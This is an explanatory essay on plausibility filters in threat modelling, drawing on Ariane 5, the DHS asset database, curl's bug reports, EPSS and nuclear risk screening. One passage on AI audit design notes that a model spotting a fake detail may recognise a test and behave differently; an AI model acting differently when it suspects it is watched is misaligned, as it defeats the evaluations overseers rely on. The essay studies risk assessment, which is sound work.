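# Plausibility Filters in Threat Modeling and the Risks They Discard

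## What is a plausibility filter?

A plausibility filter is a step in risk assessment that removes possible accidents or attacks from further study because someone judges them implausible. Engineers, regulators, security teams and AI developers all use such filters, sometimes as a written rule and more often as a habit. They can hardly avoid using them, since people can think of far more ways for a system to go wrong than anyone has the budget to study.

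The designers of the European Ariane rockets made one such decision in the software of a guidance unit. They had found seven variables that might grow too large for the space the program gave them, which would stop the unit's computer. Protecting a variable took processing time, and the designers wanted to keep the computer's workload under 80%, so they protected only four. They reasoned that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the other three in bounds. On 4 June 1996, about 30 seconds after the first Ariane 5 lifted off, one of those three, a figure related to horizontal velocity, exceeded its limit. The backup computer stopped, the active one stopped within a tenth of a second, and the rocket veered off course and broke up. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the margin had existed on the older Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up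 horizontal velocity five times faster. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against the new rocket's trajectory.

Here a shortage of computing time made a cut necessary, and the choice of what to cut was based on plausibility. Most of the filters discussed below follow the same pattern.

A threat model is an account of how a particular harm could come about, including its source, the steps, and the damage. A glossary entry on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, credits the researcher Rohin Shah with a two-part version for AI, which explains how people come to build artificial general intelligence and how it leads to catastrophe. A scenario is one specific course of events within a threat model. For example, "the guidance unit fails in flight" names a threat model, and "the velocity figure overflows half a minute after lift-off and both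 computers stop" is a scenario within it. One threat model can contain thousands of scenarios. A plausibility filter removes individual scenarios, but if it removes enough of them, the threat model is discarded too.

### Where filters act

The earliest filtering happens before anyone lists the possible failures. Someone in a meeting thinks of a failure, finds it silly and keeps quiet, and nobody records the omission. Sometimes the filter is in the instructions. In Intuitive Logics, a common method of scenario planning, participants write down the two most extreme outcomes that are "still plausible". Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, argue that this wording restricts people to what has happened before, and in their experiment participants treated "plausible" much like "probable". Risk assessors have long used a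 catch-all category, "everything else", to acknowledge that their list of possible failures is incomplete. Derbyshire and colleagues point out that the failures in this category can still come as a surprise.

A plausibility filter is easier to see when it cuts an existing list. To estimate how much AI adds to the damage from cyberattacks, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) crossed types of attacker, target and method of attack, which gave 560 combinations. It pruned these based on historical data and plausibility, removing pairings such as a hobbyist hacker against a well-guarded defence target. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), also discarded near-duplicates and cases where AI would help the attacker very little, and ended with nine scenarios.

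The judgment about hobbyists seems to describe what they can do unaided, but the project exists to estimate how much AI changes what attackers can do. That cut could therefore remove some of the cases where AI makes the largest difference. The team partly guarded against this by also looking for attacks that AI makes possible for the first time. Outsiders can raise this objection only because the team wrote down its criteria. Wisakanto, Rogero and Avyay M. (2025) complain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that current AI risk assessments often rest on selective testing and undocumented assumptions about which risks matter.

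Reports from outside an organisation get rougher triage because readers tend to judge the sender as well as the scenario. *When to dismiss an alternative hypothesis or theory?* (2023) describes considerable pressure to dismiss alternatives to an official view, commonly by calling them conspiracy theories. That label has no bearing on whether the scenario could happen. A better reason for doubt is the base rate, which is how often something is true across a class of cases, such as all hazard warnings. If most warnings prove wrong, some initial doubt is fair. But the base rate is the same for every warning in the class, so readers cannot use it to decide which ones to discard.

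People also apply plausibility filters when they design tests. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) includes a scoring guide for audits of AI models that gives the lowest marks for realism to cartoonish or contradictory scenarios. This is sensible, because a model that spots an obviously fake phone number may recognise the test and behave differently. But auditors may also avoid strange situations that the model will one day meet in real use. The gap in Ariane 5's testing had a simpler cause. The project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the guidance unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit on the path it would fly. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault.

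### Three meanings of "plausible"

Two people can agree that a scenario is implausible but mean different things. *What Does It Mean to Be «Plausible»?* (Dahlman, 2024) counts twelve meanings in writing about legal evidence alone. Three meanings matter most for screening risks.

In one sense, a scenario is plausible if someone can name a causal pathway for it, meaning a chain of steps, each of which could happen, that leads from a source to a harm. A developer's safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses the word this way and adds that the developer must be able to simulate a threat scenario along the pathway. OpenAI also has a criterion called "plausible". In an issue brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Josh Goldstein and Girish Sastry use "plausibility tests" for checks on whether an AI system can do a harmful thing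 at all. Separate stages cover how well the system does it and whether anyone uses it that way. Naming a pathway doesn't show how often the harm would occur. An inventive person can name one for almost anything, so this test removes few scenarios, but those include any real harm whose mechanism nobody has worked out yet.

In a second sense, closer to everyday usage, a scenario is plausible if it fits what the judge already knows. Connell and Keane (2006), in *A Model of Plausibility*, propose that people find a scenario plausible when many separate pieces of knowledge support it, the explanation is simple, and it needs little conjecture. On this account, "The balloon landed on the pin and burst" is more plausible than "The balloon landed on the pin and melted", because the second requires the reader to suppose a very hot pin. Their computer model takes a pair of sentences, searches a store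 of common-sense knowledge for chains of inference that link them, and gives a score from 0 to 10. The score rises with the number of chains and falls when the chains are longer or depend on something the sentences never mention. The scores tracked human ratings closely.

The score depends heavily on what is in the store. Deleting the entry for a mechanism lowers the score, even though nothing in the world has changed. A person who has never heard of the mechanism would also give a lower score.

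The third meaning is numerical. A scenario is plausible if its probability exceeds a cutoff, and assessors drop scenarios that fall below it. A cutoff differs from a limit on acceptable risk, though both can be very small numbers. US aviation rules, which Murray and colleagues cite, require that failures preventing safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. A manufacturer has to study a failure to show that it meets that limit, whereas a cutoff lets assessors drop a scenario without studying it. The weakness of a cutoff is that assessors need a probability before doing the work that would produce a good one.

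All three demand more than logical possibility, which excludes only contradictions. Dahlman's weakest legal meaning, under which a hypothesis is "plausible" if its probability is above zero, comes close to it. Filtering for logical consistency is mostly harmless, but a scenario that looks contradictory may only conflict with a false factual assumption. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) describes software rules that block inconsistent scenarios before they become tests of an AI system. Its example is a person who is immune to measles but has never had the vaccine or the infection. Many newborn babies fit that description because they carry antibodies from their mothers.

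An invented case shows how the three meanings differ. A hospital keeps its drugs in electronic cabinets that open to staff badges. One night the service that sets the cabinets' clocks sends out the wrong year, so the cabinets treat every badge as expired. Nobody can find the override key, and the nurses cannot reach the drugs for two hours.

Every step could happen, so the scenario has a causal pathway and passes on the first meaning. It fails on fit because the hospital's risk committee knows about power cuts, theft and mislabelled vials, but none of its members has ever heard of a clock locking a cabinet. Whether it passes the probability cutoff depends on where the committee sets it. Say the committee puts the chance of a wrong date at 1 in 50 per year, the chance that the cabinets then accept it at 1 in 4, and the chance that the key is then missing at 1 in 10. The chance of all three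 is 1 in 2,000 per year, so the committee would keep the scenario with a cutoff of 1 in 10,000 and drop it with a cutoff of 1 in 1,000. A scenario can also pass on fit and fail the cutoff. Losing the mains supply and both backup generators on the same night fits everything the committee knows, but the chance estimated from its maintenance records might be far below either cutoff.

A single plausibility score hides such splits. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) has judges rate scenarios from 1 to 5 on a scale it introduces as a measure of likelihood. Low scores depend on whether the mechanism has support, while a 4 goes to scenarios consistent with observed trends. It is hard to know how to act on a 2. One judge might give the cabinet scenario a 2 because it is unfamiliar, and another might give it a 4 because its mechanism is clear.

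*The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context* (Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage, 2022) treats plausibility as a combination of likelihood and strength of knowledge, which is how good the evidence and assumptions behind a judgment are. It recommends that assessors state both, giving the likelihood as a range when a single figure would be falsely precise. In the hospital example, the 1 in 4 is a guess, because nobody has ever sent a cabinet the wrong date. If the cabinets always accept it, the yearly chance rises to 1 in 500. If they accept it one time in a hundred, the chance falls to 1 in 50,000. Those figures lie on opposite sides of the 1-in-10,000 cutoff. A committee that records only "1 in 2,000" leaves out the most useful information it had, which is that the result depends on a guess that a technician with a spare cabinet could probably check in an afternoon.

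Some researchers use "plausible" to describe the quality and direction of the evidence for a risk, without attaching a probability. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) do this in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, which studies the risk that developers become unable to predict or steer an AI system. Their verdict of "weakly plausible" means that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations, not that the risk is unlikely. They refuse to dismiss a risk on weak evidence alone, but accept that society cannot spend resources on every imaginable risk. They therefore name severity and the availability of safeguards as further criteria for deciding which risks to set aside.

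Dahlman would object that none of this requires a concept beyond probability. He argues that all twelve of his meanings translate into probabilities, including the ones about thin evidence, which become the chance that further investigation would overturn the estimate. He may well be right, but the translations still differ, and a screener has to choose among them. A scenario that seems implausible at first can also turn out to be highly probable once it is investigated. In Dahlman's hypothetical murder on a small island, the police first think a man an unlikely killer because of a medical condition, then find that nobody else had the opportunity. A filter usually works on first impressions, and the scenarios it drops are not investigated further.

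### The four outcomes

A scenario may or may not describe a real risk, and the filter may keep it or drop it.

| | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| **Real risk** | Assessors study it and can act | Missed risk (false negative) |
| **No real risk** | False alarm (false positive), if someone acts on it | Effort saved |

The Ariane velocity variable was a missed risk, meaning a real risk that the filter removed. A false alarm is a scenario that people kept and acted on even though the danger was not real.

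Wrongly kept scenarios are easier to notice than wrongly dropped ones. Suppose a team starts with 1,000 scenarios, 20 of which are real risks, and its filter keeps 100, of which 15 are real. The team will spend time and money on 85 scenarios that come to nothing, and it will have to account for that spending. The five missed risks are among the 900 dropped scenarios, which nobody is studying. If the team picked 50 of those at random and studied them properly, there would be about a three-in-four chance of finding no missed risk. The filter would look too loose because the team's records would show the wasted work but probably not the missed risks.

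False alarms can be hard to recognise as errors. When people act on a warning and nothing happens, they may have wasted their effort or prevented the harm, but there is at least a record of the effort.

A missed risk can go years without causing an accident, which looks like confirmation that discarding it was right. Ariane 4 rockets flew with the same type of guidance unit and never had this failure because their early flight path kept the velocity figure low, so their successes could not have revealed the danger to Ariane 5. Sometimes a precursor occurs first, a smaller event that shows part of a later accident's causal pathway. But somebody has to connect it with a scenario the organisation has already discarded, which is hard without a record of the decision. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no justification in the source code for leaving the three variables unprotected, and concluded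 that the volume of documentation had in effect, though unintentionally, hidden the assumption from outside reviewers.

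## When does screening out scenarios improve a risk assessment?

Time spent on one scenario is time taken from the others, so dropping a scenario does some good whenever studying it would have cost more than it was worth. A short rule expresses this. Let p be the probability that the scenario happens, L the loss if it does, r the share of the expected loss that a study would avert, and c the cost of the study. The scenario merits study if

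p × L × r > c

The expected loss is p × L. The share r is below 1 because researchers may overlook the danger or find that nobody can fix it.

Suppose an accident would cost $10 billion and a study would avert 10% of the expected loss. If the accident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the expected loss is $1 million and the study is worth up to $100,000. If the chance is one in a million, the study is worth $1,000, which might pay a specialist for a day. A team that spends $50,000 studying the less likely accident averts only $1,000 of expected loss, and it may have no money left to study the more likely one.

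All this assumes that the team knows p well enough. Suppose the study would cost $20,000, and the team thinks p is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. The average of the two probabilities is about 1 in 20,000, which justifies spending about $50,000, because nearly all the expected loss comes from the case where the higher figure is right. An in-between guess of 1 in 100,000 would justify only $10,000, and the team would wrongly skip the study. Uncertainty about p can therefore be a reason to investigate, especially if a cheap first check would narrow the range. Applying the rule to one scenario at a time can also screen out many small risks that add up to a large one.

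### A list without a filter

In 2003 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began listing places that terrorists might attack. It first chose 160 sites based on the consequences of an attack, then asked states and territories for more. To be comprehensive, it kept everything they sent in the main round except duplicates. By January 2006 this National Asset Database had 77,069 entries, including a petting zoo, a doughnut shop, the Mule Day Parade and Bean Fest, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006). The database marked 11,018 entries as nationally significant and 32,631 as not, with the rest undecided.

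The department paid contractors to clean up the records, which were missing information in about seven fields on average. The Inspector General also warned that analysts would have to remove the same irrelevant entries for each analysis, when a filter at the start could have removed them once.

The department's list was also incomplete, and each state had in effect applied its own filter. Indiana had 8,591 entries and New York 5,687. New York accounted for only 2% of the country's listed banking and finance sites, ranking between North Dakota and Missouri. Florida left out its schools, although they serve as shelters in natural disasters.

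The department said critics had misunderstood the database. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* reports that officials called it an inventory from which they drew shorter lists, and that they had a separate list of about 2,200 critical sites. This is a fair response to jokes about the petting zoo, since an entry does little harm if nobody spends money on it, but it doesn't address the complaint about the work of sorting entries.

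### Scenarios that are too easy to invent

Around the same time, the security writer Bruce Schneier was attacking what he called movie-plot threats. Schneier (2009), in *Beyond Security Theater*, defines one as "an overly specific attack scenario". Schneier (2005) argued in *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* that defending against a particular plot works only if the planners guess right. If a government spends billions guarding subways and terrorists bomb a bus, it has wasted the money. Guarding the subways may even push attackers towards the bus. In the rule's terms, r is close to zero, however large p and L are. Schneier would spend the money on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help whatever the plot is.

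This argument is strong for terrorism, because terrorists can choose another target, but much weaker for accidents. Guarding against a software overflow in one part of a rocket doesn't cause one in another part, so a very specific precaution can avert the whole loss.

Specific scenarios can also help people think. In *Two Scenario Threat Modeling*, Kaplan-Moss recommends writing just two detailed ones, a worst case and a fairly likely case that would do serious harm, because people who feel they must list everything often never start. He reports from experience that two well-chosen scenarios can give nearly as much insight as a much longer exercise, but he knows of no formal study. For planners who already have a long list, Jackson and Frelinger (2009), in *Emerging Threats and Security Planning*, suggest first setting aside any new threat that existing security work can cover, then ranking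 the rest by how easily attackers could carry them out.

Some scenarios have no usable probability, only a claim that they could happen. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls arguments based on such claims mere-possibility arguments. They have the form "A can lead to B, B would be bad, so we should not do A". He points out that people can produce an unlimited number of them, since almost any action could set off a conflict that ends in war. He suggests asking whether there is an equally good story for the opposite action.

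The opposing story can take two forms. In the first, the same action might also have a good effect that is at least as plausible and important as the harm. Hansson's example is the fear that nanotechnology will produce insect-sized flying robots for military attack. Armies could also use such robots to gather intelligence, and reliable intelligence might make war less likely. In the second, the harm is just as plausible without the action. Critics warned of a "nano divide" between people with and without access to nanotechnology, but any useful new technology could create a similar divide, including one funded in place of nanotechnology.

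When the stories balance, the warning no longer counts against the action, though Hansson notes in a footnote that this alone gives no reason to go ahead. In another of his examples, the stories don't balance. A visitor to an arms factory puts a newly made pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone says it could be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is, but the visitor should still put it down, because he has nothing comparable to gain by firing.

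This test is attractive because it doesn't need a probability, but someone must still judge that the opposing story is "not less plausible", and a person who dislikes a warning may be too easily satisfied with the reply. Hansson leaves the robot example unresolved, because critics could answer that terrorists might use the robots too. The test is probably best at removing warnings that apply to everything, like the one about war.

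### Judging a report by its source

Screening by source takes less work than any of this because nobody has to assess the scenario itself. The curl project, which makes free software for transferring data over the internet with roughly thirty billion installations, has tried it. The project used to pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, from $500 for a minor one to $10,000 for a critical one. During 2025 it received a large number of worthless reports, many of them written by AI systems and describing flaws that did not exist. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote that year that each report occupied three or four of the seven people on the security team for between half an hour and three hours each. That puts c at between 1.5 and 12 hours of work.

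LWN, a news site covering free software, describes the filters that Stenberg tried. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports, which removed the motive for sending junk. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the junk had largely stopped a month later, though he wondered whether a simultaneous change of reporting site had contributed. In March the project returned to the old site, still without payments, and the junk did not come back. Ending the payments probably explains part of the decline, but AI tools were also improving.

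A rule against all AI-assisted reports would have discarded useful ones even at the height of the flood. Tsai, in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, quotes a January news report according to which Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. By April, almost every report involved AI, and 15 to 16% described a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as before the flood (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). By October, the project had received hundreds more reports in a few months, all involving AI, so the rule would have excluded every valid one. Many users still told the team to ignore the "slop". Stenberg replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that this would leave curl's users exposed to real flaws.

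The team's problem now is the volume of competent reports. About ten arrived each day for several days in October, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026. If each takes as long to handle as reports did in 2025, that is 15 to 120 hours of work a day. The team has responded by screening reports by their content. Stenberg (2026) complains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that many of the flaws AI finds depend on combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. He wants to refuse more of them, arguing that they hurt no actual user.

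In *a CVE dispute*, Stenberg (2026) describes one such refusal. curl had a bug in the code that checks whether a website's security certificate matches its name. To exploit it, an attacker would need the victim to visit an address beginning with a dot. The internet's naming system does not allow such addresses, so someone would usually have to add it on the victim's machine. The attacker would also need to run an impostor site under a matching certificate. The curl team fixed the bug but refused to give it a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, because each entry makes security teams around the world work on updates. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which rules on such disputes and sided with curl in June 2026.

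The team fixed the flaw but didn't issue a warning. If its judgment was wrong, people running older versions weren't warned of a real threat, but new versions were safe. Most plausibility filters offer less protection against a wrong judgment.

In November, a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The success rate was low partly because the team had adopted a stricter standard, under which flaws that seem "too ridiculous or unlikely" no longer count as vulnerabilities. Outsiders can read and dispute these verdicts. In a comment under Stenberg's April post, a developer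 of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, pointed out that a harmless old bug can become exploitable when someone adds a new feature. Fixing the bug removes that danger, but eleven bugs from the November batch were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote.

### Counting a filter's errors

The developers of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) can check their errors much more systematically than the curl team, which may never learn that it wrongly dismissed a flaw. EPSS is a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published software flaw within the next 30 days. It draws on about 1,400 signals, updated daily, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. Organisations that cannot fix every flaw choose a cutoff and start with the flaws that score above it.

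Thirty days later the developers can see which flaws attackers exploited. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the filter had flagged, efficiency is the share of flagged flaws that attackers exploited, and effort is the share of all published flaws that the filter flagged. Empirical Security, which supports EPSS, compares it in *Introducing EPSS v4* with the common policy of fixing every flaw that scores 7 or more out of 10 for severity.

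| | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
| EPSS version 4, with a cutoff giving similar coverage | 6% | about 75% | 47% |

Both policies miss about a quarter of the exploited flaws, but the EPSS policy takes roughly an eighth of the work. The severity score resembles L in the rule above, and the EPSS score resembles p, which here is far better at picking out the flaws attackers will use. But coverage counts every exploited flaw equally, so the quarter they miss could include some of the most damaging.

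Those figures are for version 4, released in March 2025. The current version 5, released in June 2026, rates more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports how well each version ranked exploited flaws above the rest on the same data. Version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514, on a measure where random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model would score 1.

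The developers can measure this because attackers exploit about 12,000 different flaws a month, and the evidence covers both the flaws that the filter flagged and those it dropped. They could see that version 3 had slowly become less accurate over two years, so they replaced it. But they can count only the attacks that someone detects. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that exploitation has been observed for about 6% of published flaws, and the true share must be at least a little higher.

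Nobody can measure accuracy this way for a catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose a team screens out an accident scenario because it puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 per year, when the true chance is 1 in 1,000. Thirty years without the accident would be 99.7% likely under the team's estimate and 97% likely under the true one, so a clean record barely distinguishes the two. With the $10 billion loss and 10% reduction used earlier, a study covering one year of risk would be worth $100,000 under the team's estimate and $1 million under the true one.

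## How can a large risk be discarded one small scenario at a time?

Suppose a team lists 500 ways in which a chemical plant could have a serious accident next year. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, independently of the others. The team's cutoff is 1 in 1,000, so it drops all 500. The chance that none of them happens is 0.9999^500, or about 95.1%. That leaves about a 4.9% chance of at least one accident, 49 times the cutoff, even though the team applied its rule correctly to each scenario.

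Dropping the scenarios may still have made financial sense. If each accident would cost $1 billion and a study would avert 10% of the expected loss from one scenario, that study is worth $10,000, and the team should skip it if it costs more. But a better emergency shutdown system might cut the expected loss from all 500 accidents by 10%, which would be worth about $5 million. A team that looks at scenarios one at a time may never consider it. The team would also be wrong to tell the plant's neighbours that the overall risk is below 1 in 1,000.

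A single scenario can be discarded in the same way if someone splits it into more detailed ones. The hospital committee in the first section put the chance of its clock failure at 1 in 2,000 per year, which is above a cutoff of 1 in 10,000. If a member lists the failure separately for each month, each entry has a chance of 1 in 24,000 per year, so the committee drops all twelve.

Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues (2026), engineers at the reactor maker Westinghouse, estimated in *Screening of Other External Hazards* how often a meteorite would land close enough to devastate a nuclear plant. They divided meteorites into 17 classes by size. Under current US guidance, the cutoff for the newest plants is about 1 in 100 million per year. Sixteen of the classes each fall below it, so screening them one at a time would discard all sixteen, even though their combined frequency is about 3.5 in 100 million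 per year. The engineers instead added up the classes and concluded that they could not drop meteorites without further work.

### Several tests in a row

Many filters keep a scenario only if it passes all of several tests. OpenAI, for example, has five criteria for deciding which catastrophic risks to track. Suppose that each of five tests wrongly rejects 10% of real risks, and that the tests err independently. Then only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of real risks pass all five. Depending on how the errors overlap, the true share could range from 50%, if each test rejects different risks, to 90%, if all five reject the same ones.

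Teams use several tests because together they remove most of the scenarios that aren't real risks. Suppose a list of 1,000 scenarios contains 20 real risks, and each test independently removes 10% of the real risks and half of the others. After five tests, about 12 real risks and 31 others remain, leaving 43 scenarios to study. If the team also kept scenarios that failed only one test, it would have about 18 real risks and 184 others. Whether six more real risks justify studying 153 more false ones depends on how bad the six could be, which the team cannot know when it chooses the rule.

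### Failures with a shared cause

Assessors often drop a scenario because several safeguards would have to fail at once. If two barriers each fail 1 time in 1,000, and the failures are unrelated, both fail together 1 time in a million. But if 5% of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a technician repeating a mistake, that cause alone defeats both barriers 5 times in 100,000, which is 50 times the first estimate. Adding a third barrier of the same kind would lower the estimate for unrelated failures to 1 in a billion, but if the shared cause disabled that barrier too, the actual chance of all three failing would stay near 5 in 100,000.

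This is why the backup guidance computer could not save Ariane 5. Spare equipment protects against random faults in one unit, but the overflow came from a design that both computers shared.

The same mistake can occur in work on AI risk, because it often multiplies the probabilities of successive steps. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook how the probabilities of different events depend on each other.

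### When the argument behind the estimate is wrong

The calculations so far take the probabilities of the individual scenarios as given. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what happens when the reasoning behind a probability contains a mistake. Let X be a catastrophe and A the statement that a safety report's argument is sound. The report can give only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. A decision-maker needs P(X), which is

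P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the report puts the chance of the catastrophe at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it does. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under 1 in a billion to the total, and the case where it is flawed contributes 1 in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure. With a cutoff of 1 in 10 million, the reader would drop the scenario using the report's figure but keep it using the corrected one. A more precise calculation would not help, because even if the report's figure fell to 1 in a trillion, the total would still be about 1 in a million.

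*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a conference talk in which the physicist Mangano spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>. Nobody can be anywhere near that sure of an argument, so almost all the remaining risk comes from the chance that it is wrong.

Ord and colleagues cite some evidence on how often arguments are wrong. One estimate is that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers got the scrutiny that those in top journals get. A separate study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and copying. Many of these errors would not change a conclusion, but large errors happen even in serious work with known dangers. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 predicted an explosion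 of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people feared that it could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An analysis that formed a key part of the safety report put the chance below 2 in a billion per year. Its argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

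The safety case had a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions of the same kind have not destroyed the Earth. But nobody could be alive to observe a destroyed Earth, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. When they corrected for it, they put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, which is lower than the previous upper limit.

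That outcome is also a reason to be cautious about the formula. A bad argument for safety can have a true conclusion, and the formula's result depends heavily on P(X|not A), which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part to estimate. If the reader in the example had set that probability at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would have been 2 in a billion, only twice the report's figure.

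For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable loss. The disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, so if society accepts at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, P(not A), multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, P(X|not A), has to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without justifying it. A physicist could reply that nobody has given a reason for a higher one. The formula doesn't settle this disagreement, but it identifies P(X|not A) as the probability in dispute.

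If a report that states a risk of 1 in a billion is flawed, the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. With a stated risk of 50%, it could be as far below the figure as above it. Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to themselves. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the reader's estimate is still about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's.

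The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. The safety case for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider had three layers. The first was that any black holes would decay almost at once. The second was that if they did not decay, they would keep their electric charge, and in that case those made by cosmic rays should already have done harm. The third was that any lasting, neutral black holes that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. But arguments can share a cause of failure, just as barriers can, and three written by the same people from the same physics are unlikely to be fully independent.

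### How nuclear engineers account for what they drop

A probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant starts from events that could disrupt its operation, such as a broken pipe or the loss of outside power. Analysts trace the sequences of equipment failures and human errors that could follow, then add up the frequencies of the sequences that damage the reactor core to get the core damage frequency. A large plant has far too many sequences to count, so analysts drop some at two stages.

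Analysts start by screening whole hazards. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) sets out the procedure for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Analysts first remove hazards that cannot affect the plant, such as avalanches at a desert site. For others they may make a bounding estimate, which assumes the worst believable case. They might assume that any fire in a room destroys everything in it and that nothing puts the fire out. If the resulting risk is still negligible, they can drop the fire without a detailed study. Comparing a risk with a cutoff requires only an upper limit, which usually takes much less work than a good estimate.

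The second stage, truncation, happens inside the calculation. Analysts draw a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to disable a system, and a computer searches it for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to disable the system. Dezfuli (1984) described trees with more than 1,000 basic failures. Analysts usually neglected cut sets with probabilities below a cutoff they chose subjectively. Under the NRC's *Regulatory Guide 1.200* (2020), the core damage frequency must be stable when the analyst lowers the cutoff further. If a cutoff ten times lower adds 1% to the total, the dropped combinations probably mattered little, but if it adds 30%, the original cutoff was too high.

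Drouin and colleagues also limit the total that analysts may drop. Each accident sequence they screen out should contribute less than 1% of the core damage frequency for its hazard, and all the dropped sequences together should contribute less than 5%. For a hazard that damages the core once in 100,000 years, analysts could drop sequences rarer than 1 in 10 million per year, as long as the dropped sequences together stayed below 5 in 10 million per year. If the total is too high, analysts have to lower the 1% limit. According to the guidance, the second limit is meant to prevent analysts from splitting sequences into pieces small enough to drop. Under such a limit, the hospital committee would have had to count all twelve months together.

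Other checks deal with shared causes. An earthquake may break every pump of the same type, so analysts have to consider such failures together before they drop any of them. The guidance also suggests using a probability of at least 1 in 100,000 for any combination of operator errors, because such errors are rarely independent and an operator may fall ill. If an accident requires three errors, each with a 1 in 100 chance, multiplying would give 1 in a million. An analyst who wants to drop a sequence based on a figure below the minimum must first study how the errors depend on each other.

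Analysts must also consider milder versions of a hazard, because the worst possible flood may be rare enough to ignore while a once-a-century flood still damages the core often enough to matter. They must also review earlier decisions when the plant changes. They may have dropped tornadoes from the assessment because barriers protect the plant from flying debris, but that reason no longer holds if workers move a barrier for maintenance. The Ariane project had no working equivalent of this review when it reused the older rocket's software.

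These checks are demanding, and Fiely and colleagues argue that they have become too demanding. Older plants can drop an external hazard that adds less than 1 in a million per year to the risk of core damage, which is 1% of a total of 1 in 10,000. The NRC expects analysts to adjust this cutoff for safer designs, so a plant with a total near 1 in a million has a cutoff near 1 in 100 million. The safer plant therefore needs more analysis of the same meteorites. Often there is hardly any data. For solar flares larger than any on record, the engineers had 400 years of sunspot observations with no such flare. They counted zero flares as half a flare, a common statistical convention, and got a frequency of 1 in 800 per year. Multiplying by an assumed 1 in a million chance that such a flare causes core damage gives about 1 in 800 million per year. That is below the cutoff, but moderate flares are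 more frequent and push the combined risk from flares above it.

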